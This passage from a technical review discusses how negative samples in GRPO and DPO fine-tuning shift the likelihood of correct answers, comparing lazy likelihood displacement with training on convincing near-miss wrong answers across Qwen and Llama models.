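The likelihood of the right answers hardly rose for some questions and fell for others, which Deng and colleagues call lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the negative weights, the likelihood of the same answers often rose several times as much. In the questions with the smallest gains, the wrong answers were nearly correct or had reached the right result in the wrong format. In their theory, as in Razin and colleagues' theory of DPO, the displacement grows as the hidden embeddings of right and wrong answers become more alike.

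*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call tools such as search engines. It finds that similarity plays the same role, and that wrong answers do more damage when the model had assigned them low probability, which is consistent with the squeezing effect.

However, the negative weights weren't harmful overall. When Deng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on right answers alone, its average score was 1.3% lower than with GRPO. As with DPO, displacement can be harmless if the probability goes to other right answers. Deng and colleagues' remedy keeps the negative weights but reduces them for the tokens that most hold back the probability of right answers, which are often part of correct steps. It improved on GRPO in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

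In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue, by contrast, that a model learns more from near misses than from obvious errors. They used reinforcement learning with a reversed reward to train a separate model to write wrong answers with convincing reasoning. They then used DPO to further train three models that had already been through GRPO. The preferred responses were each model's own right answers, and the dispreferred ones were either the separate model's convincing wrong answers or ordinary wrong answers from rejection sampling.

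The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks, recalculated because the paper's own averages divide the seven scores by eight.

| Model | After GRPO | Then DPO, ordinary wrong answers | Then DPO, convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Convincing wrong answers did better than ordinary ones in all three models, but they beat GRPO alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper reports a 2.03% improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't match its table. That model's whole gain came from ARC, a set of science questions, and its average on the other six benchmarks fell slightly. Badly formatted answers might explain the large drop for Qwen2.5-3B with ordinary wrong answers, since its score on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, fell to 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

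The two findings about near misses can both be true. Di and colleagues' fabricated answers mostly contain a false fact or a misapplied theorem, so training against them discourages real errors. The near misses that Deng and colleagues examined included correct solutions that failed only on format, and almost everything the update made less likely in those solutions was worth keeping.
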